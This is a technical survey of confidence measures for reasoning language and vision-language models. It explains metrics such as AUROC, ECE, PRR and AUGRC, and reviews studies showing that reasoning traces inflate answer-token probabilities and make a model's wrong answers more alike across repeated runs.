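# Confidence measures beyond token probabilities for language and vision models that reason

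## Confidence scores for reasoned answers and how they are judged

A confidence score is a number that a system computes for an AI model's answer, meant to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call the study of such scores uncertainty quantification. Language models need these scores because the models' errors are hard to spot. A wrong answer is as fluent as a right one, and a model that reasons first may produce a page of orderly argument before giving a wrong answer.

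### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A vision-language model (VLM) works the same way, but its input also includes an image, which an encoder turns into a series of vectors that the model processes alongside the words.

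A token probability is therefore a probability about text. If a model continuing "The capital of Australia is" puts 0.85 on "Canberra" and 0.10 on "Sydney", the 0.85 is its probability that "Canberra" comes next. That number often tracks the chance that the answer is right, but wording alone can make the two differ. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer in different tokens. A model that could write either splits its probability between them, so each wording gets a lower probability than the answer itself. Length also distorts the number, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given all the text before it. An answer of ten tokens with 0.95 at every step comes out at about 0.60.

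A model that reasons writes out its steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Some models do this because the prompt asks for it, a technique known as chain of thought, and others have learned to do it in training. The traces can be very long. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens for a single run. Software then extracts the final answer. An answer-token score is any confidence score built only from the probabilities of the tokens in that short answer. Because those tokens come after the trace, their probabilities depend on it as well as on the question, which is why reasoning tends to weaken these scores.

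### Answering selectively

The main use of a confidence score is to decide when a system should withhold an answer. The system gives only the answers that score at or above a set threshold. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe how withheld cases can be sent to a human operator, a safeguard they consider crucial where errors have serious consequences, as in healthcare. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, should also lower the risk.

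*Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores the actions of AI agents using the token probabilities of a second model. On 2,388 calls from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, 69.2% of all calls were correct, compared with 74.3% of the half with the higher confidence scores. On a smaller set of 238 calls, which included deliberately corrupted ones, keeping only the higher-scoring half raised accuracy from 61.3% to 83.2%.

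However, abstention does not catch errors that receive high confidence scores. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) describes traces that settle confidently on a wrong hypothesis, and concludes that no adjustment within a single trace removes these errors. It also warns of automation bias, in which people may defer to an answer because its confidence score is high, even when its reasoning is flawed.

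### What the measures read

Answer-token scores are the usual baseline. The alternatives draw on other evidence, and what they draw on largely settles who can use them.

| Measure | What it reads | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token score | Probabilities of the tokens in the final answer | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | Final answers from K runs on the same question | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of the answers from K runs | Text, plus a way to judge whether two answers mean the same; some versions also use token probabilities |
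| Self-reported confidence | The model's own estimate that it is right | Text for a stated number; token probabilities for the chance of a "yes" |
| Trace measures | Length of the reasoning, hedging, signs of doubt | Text, if the provider shows the trace |
| Document checks | Support for the answer's claims in retrieved documents | Text and the documents |
| Image tests | Change in the answer when the image changes | Repeated runs with altered images; text or token probabilities, depending on the version |

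Agreement, the simplest alternative, is the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer. If seven of ten runs match, agreement is 0.7. Semantic entropy also uses repeated runs but groups the answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer. With a reasoning model, both measures require generating a full trace for every run.

Document checks differ somewhat from the rest. Liang and colleagues check for what they call grounding, meaning that the supplied text supports the answer, and they separate it from correctness. An answer can follow its source faithfully and still be false if the source is wrong.

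Many people use a model through an online service that returns only text, which researchers call black-box access. Liang and colleagues use "gray-box" for access to token probabilities and "white-box" for access to the model's internal states, whereas Vashurin and colleagues call both white-box, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a method will work on a given service. When only text is available, *Proxy Confidence* takes its probabilities from a surrogate model, and a user can estimate semantic entropy without probabilities from how often each meaning appears among sampled answers.

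Confidence measures may lose less than expected by ignoring a model's internals. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, giving them progressively more information from inside the model. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, features drawn from the meanings of sampled answers reached 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, then adding the model's hidden states raised it to 0.908, and adding the contributions of its individual components raised it to 0.910. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the same additions raised AUROC from 0.796 to 0.807. These classifiers learned from labelled answers, and the questions did not call for long reasoning, so the result is encouraging for text-only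 measures on reasoned answers but not conclusive.

### Ranking and calibration

People judge a confidence score by its ranking quality and its calibration. Ranking quality measures how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. If the score is well calibrated, the numbers should also match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are right.

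A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the score is 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one. A threshold between the two values removes every error and keeps every right answer. But someone who read the scores as probabilities of being right would expect about one error in the 100 answers, when there are actually 40.

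The standard measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. All hundred answers above fall into the top bin. Their average score is 0.986 and 60% are right, so the ECE is about 0.39, which is very poor even though the score makes no ranking mistakes.

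Conversely, if 60% of a model's answers are right and every answer gets a score of 0.6, the ECE is zero but the score is useless for choosing among the answers. Liang and colleagues make this point about any constant score equal to the model's accuracy, and they note that papers often report ranking results as calibration.

For selective answering, the ranking matters more than the scale, and it also makes practical sense to put the ranking first because a bad scale is easier to repair. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) observes that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves selective accuracy unchanged. An engineer with a set of labelled answers can therefore fit an increasing curve from raw scores to observed quality and get better numbers without changing the order, but such a curve cannot fix a poor ranking.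 Vashurin and colleagues fit the curve with a form of isotonic regression, which ensures that it never reverses direction. They also tried replacing each score with the average quality of its bin, and warn that this can change the ranking unpredictably.

The measures in the table also have scales that differ too much to compare fairly on ECE. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC for this reason. Models often misjudge the scale when they state a confidence, and agreement moves in coarse steps that depend on K. With ten runs, it can only take values such as 0.6 or 0.7. Much of the field has made the same choice. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tried to predict correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures. Calibration still matters when a person has to weigh the number itself, for example when a doctor sees "90%" beside a diagnosis.

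### Five answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidence 0.9 (right), 0.8 (wrong), 0.7 (right), 0.6 (right) and 0.4 (wrong).

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence score. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4, there are six pairs. The right answer at 0.9 scores above both wrong ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.6 score above only the one at 0.4. Four of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.67. A score with no information gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The scores in *Proxy Confidence* had an AUROC of 0.60 on the BFCL calls, where keeping the more confident half gained five percentage points, and 0.79 on the set of 238, where it gained twenty-two.

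ECE is of little use on so few answers because it depends heavily on the number of bins. With ten bins, each answer is alone in its bin and the ECE is 0.40. With a single bin, the ECE is 0.08, the difference between the average confidence of 0.68 and the accuracy of 0.60.

A risk-coverage curve follows the system as the threshold comes down and it accepts one more answer at a time.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Accepted errors as a share of all five |
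|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The third column is the selective risk. An operator who can tolerate one error in four could answer four of the five questions, while one who can tolerate none could answer only the first. The average of the third column, 0.30, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes as the mean selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage.

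The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) runs through the same steps from the other end, throwing out the least confident answer first. The accuracy of what remains goes from 60% to 75%, 67%, 50% and finally 100%, an average of 70.3%. An oracle that threw out the two wrong answers first would have 60%, 75% and then 100% three times, an average of 87%. Random rejection stays at 60% on average. PRR is the share of the oracle's advantage over random rejection that the score achieves:

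PRR = (70.3 − 60) / (87 − 60) = 0.38

A perfect ranking gets a PRR of 1, random rejection gets 0, and a ranking worse than chance gets a negative value. Vashurin and colleagues recorded −0.51 for one self-report method on answers of 7 to 24 characters, which is outside the 0-to-1 scale given in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). PRR can also be used with graded quality, such as partial credit or translation quality, whereas AUROC needs each answer marked right or wrong.

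### When accuracy and ranking mix

AURC is flawed because it depends heavily on where the most confident error ranks, as the five answers show. Moving the wrong answer at 0.8 up one place, to the top of the list, raises AURC from 0.30 to 0.50, but moving it down one place lowers AURC only to 0.20. Each move reverses one pair, so AUROC changes by the same amount both times, falling to 0.50 with the move up and rising to 0.83 with the move down.

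*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports the same distortion in real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method with both lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. This was due to a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

The objection also applies to PRR. When answers are simply right or wrong, PRR as Vashurin and colleagues define it is AURC reversed and rescaled, and the same two moves change it from 0.38 to −0.36 or to 0.75. A common practice that reduces the problem is to compute PRR over only the first half of the rejection curve, as *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) does on the ground that nobody would reject more than half of the cases. For the five answers, PRR would then be the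 same whether the first error came first, second or third.

Traub and colleagues' own remedy is to change what the curve measures. In place of the error rate among accepted answers they use the last column of the table, the share of all questions on which the system gives a wrong answer. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC, where lower is better. For right-or-wrong answers they derive a formula, with acc standing for accuracy:

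AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

The five answers give 0.33 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16. Moving the wrong answer up or down one place now changes the result by 0.04. When Traub and colleagues compared thirteen confidence scores on six sets of images, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six sets.

The formula also shows that AUGRC combines ranking quality with accuracy. Its first term measures how often errors outrank right answers. The second depends only on accuracy, and even a perfect ranking can't remove it, because a system that answers every question includes all its errors in its output. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.60 and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUGRC is 0.048 + 0.080 = 0.128. A second model has an accuracy of 0.80 but an AUROC of only 0.60. Its AUGRC is 0.064 + 0.020 = 0.084, which is clearly better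 because lower values are better. With random confidence scores, the second model's AUGRC would be 0.10, still better than the first model's.

AUGRC is still useful for choosing a system to deploy, where the goal is to let few wrong answers through, whether by better accuracy or better ranking. It is misleading as a test of whether the confidence score itself has improved. This matters when evaluating reasoning, which often changes accuracy and ranking together.

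*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports such a case for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-IT on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. With chain of thought, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%. The AUGRC of the plain answer probability improved from 0.143 to 0.126, but its PRR fell from 0.432 to 0.219. The two measures disagree because the accuracy term in the AUGRC formula fell from 0.066 to 0.044, while the term for misordered pairs rose only from 0.077 to 0.082. These values imply that AUROC fell from about 0.67 to about 0.61. The model made fewer mistakes, but its answer probabilities became worse at distinguishing them from correct answers.

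## Why reasoning weakens scores built on answer-token probabilities

The loss of ranking quality on MathVista also occurred with other models and benchmarks. Welch and colleagues prompted four vision-language models to reason on four sets of questions, and the PRR of the plain answer probability fell in all sixteen combinations. They propose that this happens because the trace has usually revealed the answer by the time the model writes its final answer.

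### Four scores built from the same probabilities

Suppose a final answer has L tokens, and call the probabilities that the model gave them p₁ to p_L. Maximum sequence probability (MSP), the plain answer probability, is their product:

MSP = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Perplexity averages the logarithms instead, which removes the penalty on long answers:

Perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L)

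Perplexity is 1 when every token has probability 1 and rises as the probabilities fall, so low values mean high confidence. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an MSP of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.67, while a four-token answer with 0.75 at every step has an MSP of 0.32 and a perplexity of 1.33. The shorter answer therefore gets higher confidence under MSP, and the longer one under perplexity. When the answer is a single option letter, perplexity is 1/MSP, so both scores rank the answers identically.

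Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. It averages, over the positions in the answer, the entropy of the model's whole distribution at that position:

Mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L) / L

H_l = −Σ P_l(v) log P_l(v), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary

When the chosen token has probability 0.5, MSP is 0.5 however the remaining probability is distributed. But the entropy at that position is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 3.00 if a hundred other tokens share it equally.

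Monte Carlo sequence entropy uses K sampled answers, a₁ to a_K, and averages their negative log-probabilities:

Monte Carlo sequence entropy = −(log P(a₁) + log P(a₂) + … + log P(a_K)) / K

A length-normalized version divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in that answer.

This last score reflects disagreement among repeated runs when the model answers without a trace, but it can miss that disagreement when the model reasons first. Suppose a model without a trace gives "2" and "3" a probability of 0.5 each. Every sampled answer then contributes −log 0.5, and the score is 0.69. Now suppose the model reasons first, and five of ten traces end in "2" and five in "3". Each answer's probability might be 0.99, because the trace before it has already reached that answer, so each contributes only 0.01. The score drops to 0.01, although the answers are still evenly split.

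The reason is that the formula now estimates the entropy of the answer A once the trace R is known. For a given question, this is

H(A | R) = H(A) − I(A; R)

where H(A) is the entropy of the answer across all possible traces, and I(A; R) is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the trace reveals about the answer. Disagreement between runs that reach different conclusions falls almost entirely into the term that is subtracted. Taking more samples does not bring it back. When Welch and colleagues increased K on MathVista, agreement became a steadily better confidence score, but Monte Carlo sequence entropy fluctuated and gained little.

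### How a trace settles the answer in advance

Welch and colleagues call the underlying effect implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the right answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning. Before any reasoning, the probability of "3" depends on how strongly the question and image support it over other lengths. Each sentence of the trace then makes some answers less consistent with the preceding text. Once the trace concludes that the length is 3 inches, any other final answer would contradict it, so "3" becomes very probable and the answer-token score is higher than it was without reasoning.

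By this point, the score mainly measures how well the answer fits the reasoning trace. The effect is "implicit" because the trace doesn't have to contain the answer word for word, as long as it points to one conclusion. Text-only models behave similarly. In *Think or Not?* (2025), the entropy over possible answers falls with each reasoning step, and the paper uses this drop to decide when a model can stop reasoning.

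To track how confidence rises during reasoning, Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B-IT's MathVista traces at successive points, inserted the marker that opens the final answer, and measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. They then subtracted the probability of the same answer with no trace. The difference grew at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. Welch and colleagues treat this as the signature of implicit answer conditioning, in which reasoning raises average confidence by about the same amount whether or not the answer is correct.

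The ranking gets worse only if the rise varies between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how plainly the trace states its conclusion. An equal average rise is not enough by itself. The scores also crowd together near 1, where differences in the rise can easily reverse the order.

Welch and colleagues showed an extreme case of this effect on 200 MathVista questions. They had the model reason and answer, then do so again several times in the same conversation, with all the earlier text still in view. After a single round, the log-probability of the answer moved close to zero, meaning a probability close to 1. They stress that the model had become more likely to repeat its answer without becoming more accurate.

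### Longer traces and repeated answers

Welch and colleagues correlated the number of reasoning tokens with each confidence score, controlling for whether the answer was correct, and found that longer traces went with lower confidence. This is evidence against the rival explanation that confidence rises simply because more text precedes the answer. Harder questions tend to produce longer traces, which is also why trace length can itself serve as a confidence score.

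They then counted how often each trace mentioned the final answer. This works best on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, because the answers are short phrases that software can find in the trace. With Qwen3-VL-32B-IT, the more often a trace mentioned the answer, the more probable the answer tokens were. The pattern also held among wrong answers alone, and for answer-token scores it held across all the datasets and prompted models. Agreement and self-reported confidence had almost no correlation with the number of mentions.

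However, counting mentions of an answer can't show whether the repetition causes the answer's high probability. The question might have strongly suggested the answer from the start, causing both. Settling this requires changing the trace while keeping the answer fixed.

### Masking the answer in the trace

Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-IT on the 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the trace contained the model's answer. They masked every exact occurrence of that answer in the trace, left the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its token probabilities. Accuracy therefore stayed at 57.7%, and any change in PRR had to come from how the scores ranked the answers. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens in each trace.

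| Score | PRR without reasoning | PRR with the full trace | PRR with answer mentions masked | PRR with random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| Perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

Masking the answer recovered 94% of the PRR lost to reasoning for MSP, but only 63% for mean token entropy. Random masking recovered 19% for MSP. These results are strong evidence that explicit mentions of the answer caused much of the loss on these questions.

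Exact mentions of the answer may not explain the whole effect, because masking them leaves in place synonyms and reasoning that implies the answer without naming it. The control, which masks random tokens, is also imperfect. Many random tokens are function words or formatting marks, whereas the answer is usually a noun in an important sentence. A stricter control would mask other content words, such as alternatives rejected in the trace. The traces were also short, averaging about 49 tokens on OK-VQA. Those from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, averaged 295 tokens, but the masking test was not run on that model.

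The same test gave a different result on MathVista. MSP had a PRR of 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 with it. Masking the answer raised the PRR with reasoning only to 0.200, while random masking lowered it to −0.032, slightly worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking disrupts tokens that the mathematical working depends on. For example, the number 3 may be both the final answer and a quantity in the calculation, so masking it can also remove part of the working.

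Masking the answer gave a much higher PRR than masking the same amount of other text at random, by similar margins on the two benchmarks (0.27 on OK-VQA and 0.23 on MathVista). But on MathVista, masking the answer recovered less than half of the ranking quality lost to reasoning. The test can't show whether this was because the conclusion was still implicit in the working or because the masks themselves did harm.

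### Confidence in text-only models

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, looked for the same inflation on text-only questions. They gave the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU to seven models, including GPT-4o and several open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. They asked each model for the option letter alone and, separately, for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

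Part of the average rise in confidence could reflect better answers, since accuracy also rose. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option under both prompts, which makes accuracy identical. ECE still rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were better calibrated with reasoning, so gains in accuracy can outweigh the added confidence.

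These results concern calibration. The larger rise in probability for wrong answers is more relevant to ranking, because it narrows the average probability gap between right and wrong answers. That larger rise may partly be a ceiling effect, since right answers start with higher probabilities and have less room to rise.

One of their examples does not fit neatly with implicit answer conditioning. The question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning trace, the model called all four symptoms, including slow heartbeat, but then chose slow heartbeat, which was correct. Its confidence was about ten percentage points higher than without reasoning, even though its reasoning contradicted the choice. In another example, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and chose a wrong option with a probability of 94%, compared with more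 than 99% after correct reasoning. So these probabilities can still carry a little information about correctness, but within a narrow range near 100%.

### A change of sign in Qwen3-8B

A stronger claim is that after reasoning, a higher answer probability can become a sign of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Differences in training therefore can't explain differences between the two modes.

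Althoubi fitted a linear formula that uses six signals, including agreement, trace length and the log-probability of the answer, to predict whether an answer is correct. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on answer log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, it was already negative with thinking off, at −0.080, and fell to −0.379 with thinking on. It was also negative in two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and positive in two Gemma-3 models that had no reasoning training.

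Althoubi's interpretation is close to implicit answer conditioning. If the trace fixes the answer before the model writes it, the log-probability measures how strongly the trace points to that answer, so a wrong answer gets a high score when the trace points to it strongly.

However, log-probability could still be a weak but positive signal on its own, because a coefficient in a joint formula describes what a signal adds when the other five stay the same. The reversal means that among answers with equal agreement, length and so on, those with higher log-probability were more often wrong. The coefficients come from a single fit on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and have no confidence intervals, so a value such as −0.176 could shift with different data. The reversal also appeared at only one of the two sizes, which is reason enough not to treat it as a general law.

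Switching off the thinking mode also doesn't stop the model from working through a problem in its reply. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem on average, against 7,100 with it on, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning. This may explain why the model's answer-token entropy was a poor score in both modes, with an average AUROC over five benchmarks of 0.580 with thinking off and 0.542 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were 0.517 with thinking off and 0.521 with it on.

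### Exceptions among vision-language models

Answer-token scores do not always become uninformative when models reason. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, gave four vision-language models the same 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in an image. The models tended to be more confident in "yes" than in "no", whether or not they were right, so Singal looked only at "yes" answers and measured how well entropy separated objects that were in the image from objects that were not.

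| Model | AUROC of answer entropy | AUROC of entropy in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no trace) | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, where it wrote a trace | 0.602 | 0.608 |

As a confidence measure, answer entropy was no better than chance for the Qwen model that reasons and excellent for the one that does not. Singal attributes this gap to the reasoning trace alone, but the two models are separately trained versions of one base model, so training may account for some of it. Answer entropy remained useful in GLM-4.1V, even though that model wrote a trace almost every time. Singal attributes the difference between GLM-4.1V and the Qwen reasoning model to how their developers trained them.

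The two Thinking models each gave only 34 or 35 wrong "yes" answers, and with so few errors an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1. The drop from 0.899 to 0.492 is far too large to be noise, and the difference between the Qwen and GLM models is probably real. GLM's difference between 0.759 for the trace and 0.716 for the answer could well be chance, as could the two InternVL3 figures, which are based on 17 errors. All runs used greedy decoding, and sampled answers might behave differently.

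The effect also depends on the task. On HallusionBench, which uses altered images, charts and visual illusions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answer entropy recovered to 0.662 among "yes" answers. In Welch and colleagues' tests of the same model, Monte Carlo sequence entropy improved on MMMU-Pro-Vision, which presents expert-level questions as images, with a PRR of 0.556 against 0.447 for the version that doesn't reason. One possible explanation is that the trace more often ends without a firm conclusion on harder questions, so the answer-token probabilities still reflect some real uncertainty.

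Some models even become less certain when told to think. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studies vision-language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning and reports that entropy over the answer letters was highest when the prompt asked for thinking before the answer. Writing a trace therefore doesn't always inflate confidence, though this result doesn't show whether the extra entropy was on the wrong answers.

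### Entropy over the whole trace

If answer tokens come too late to be informative, an obvious remedy is to use the probabilities of earlier tokens. Whole-trace entropy is the mean token entropy of the reasoning, with or without the answer. Most reasoning tokens precede the conclusion, so their entropy still reflects the points where the model could plausibly have continued differently. Including the answer hardly affects the average because the answer is so short. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 1,400 reasoning tokens per question and one or two answer tokens.

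In Singal's table, trace entropy did better than answer entropy for all three models that reason, but the margin was large only for Qwen. On HallusionBench, the Qwen model's trace entropy reached 0.764 among "yes" answers, against 0.662 for answer entropy, with 129 errors. Singal also pooled POPE and HallusionBench and obtained 0.786, which is higher than the result on either benchmark alone. Some of that score must come from telling the two benchmarks' questions apart, so the separate figures are a better guide.

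Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, ran two Qwen3-VL Thinking models and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. For each of the nine model-benchmark pairs, they compared entropy over the full response with entropy over the part after the thinking section (answer entropy). Full-response entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine pairs, by between 0.54 and 1.46 standard deviations. Answer entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in only three pairs. The difference was not significant in five others, and for GLM on HallusionBench, answer entropy was lower for wrong answers, averaging 0.055 compared with 0.096 for right ones.

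That last result complicates Singal's exception. Answer entropy was informative for the GLM model on POPE, while a later GLM model on HallusionBench was more certain when it was wrong. Both results can be right because the model versions, tasks and decoding settings differ, but anyone using answer entropy would have to check it on their own model and task.

Full-response entropy also carried over to new tasks better than answer entropy. Raghu and Pandev fitted a simple predictor of correctness on one benchmark and tested it on another, and full-response entropy did better in 16 of 18 transfers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.639 to 0.850. The analysis left out responses that hit the token limit, including 125 of the smallest model's 300 MMMU-Pro responses, though a warning would often be most useful for such responses. Entropy also can't show whether a model has stopped attending to the image, because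 the model can write fluent, low-entropy text without using the image.

For text-only models, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) keeps more of the detail that averaging loses. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues tracked entropy and two other measures of uncertainty token by token, and summarized each curve by its early, middle and late levels, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They also built curves for the answer by computing, at each step, how uncertain the model was about the answer it would eventually give. They trained classifiers on each set of features to predict correctness.

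On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, features of the trace itself gave higher AUROCs than features of the answer for all five models (0.72 to 0.79 against 0.64 to 0.76). On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, they did so for three models, and for the other two both kinds of features were close to chance. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The classifiers learned from labelled answers, so their AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of raw entropy. The best classifier that used only the first 300 tokens of each trace reached 0.801 on GSM8K, about as good as the best result from complete traces, although 300 tokens can be most of a short solution.

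Whole-trace entropy requires token probabilities for both the reasoning and the answer. If a service returns only text, its users have to estimate uncertainty from the answers themselves.

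## Agreement among repeated answers

To compute agreement, the system samples K reasoning traces for the same question. It extracts the final answer from each trace and converts it to a standard form, so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same number. It then outputs the most common answer, and the confidence score is the share of traces that gave that answer. For example, if six of ten traces give 12, three give 14 and one gives 9, the system outputs 12 with a confidence score of 0.6.

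Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting among a model's repeated answers in 2022, under the name self-consistency. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that the method was meant to raise accuracy. Others later used the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. That use needs its own evidence, because voting can make a model more accurate on average even if large majorities are often wrong.

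### Small samples and cost

The way answers are extracted can distort the score. In Althoubi's experiments, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until the software excluded replies that matched no option. Extraction also needs a rule for handling replies with no readable answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drops them before the vote, whereas Ding counts them as wrong.

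With only three runs, agreement must be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many questions tie. Agreement is also noisy when there are few runs. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer's share typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.14 over ten runs and by about 0.06 over fifty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared each answer from a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model with three extra samples. Agreement with these samples was the weakest confidence signal for both models, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples supported the original answer in four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of the Sonnet model's eight.

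Repeating full traces also uses many tokens. In Althoubi's tests, the Qwen3 models averaged 6,324 tokens per run with reasoning on, so eight runs came to about 50,000 tokens per question. Stopping once the answers reach a consensus can avoid much of this sampling. In Ding's simulation, this rule used 19.8 runs on average instead of 50, and the majority answers were wrong no more often.

### When wrong answers coincide

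Agreement works as a confidence score if a model's answers vary more when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose three of eight runs are right. If the five wrong answers all differ, the right answer wins the vote with an agreement of 0.375. If the five are identical, the wrong answer wins with 0.625. The individual runs are equally accurate in both cases, but the score is higher when the vote is wrong.

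Error collision measures this directly. It is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from different runs, are the same. If n runs are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

Error collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

with the sum running over the different wrong answers. For four wrong samples split 3 and 1, this is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. It would be 1 if all four matched and 0 if all four differed.

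Althoubi used error collision to test whether reasoning makes a model's mistakes more uniform. Eight open models each answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. Half of the samples come from the central comparison, between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and the same models with it off. The problems come from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain open-ended mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions with ten options.

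| Benchmark | Collision, 8B, reasoning off | Collision, 8B, reasoning on | Collision, 32B, reasoning off | Collision, 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Collision rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Most individual differences are imprecise, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence for an increase comes from the consistent direction. This evidence is weaker than ten independent comparisons would provide, because all ten come from two closely related models.

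Reasoning also reduced the variety of answers on open-ended problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. Part of that drop comes from better accuracy, since all correct answers to a problem are the same. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. Both modes used every available option, so collision rose because the wrong answers were concentrated on fewer of them.

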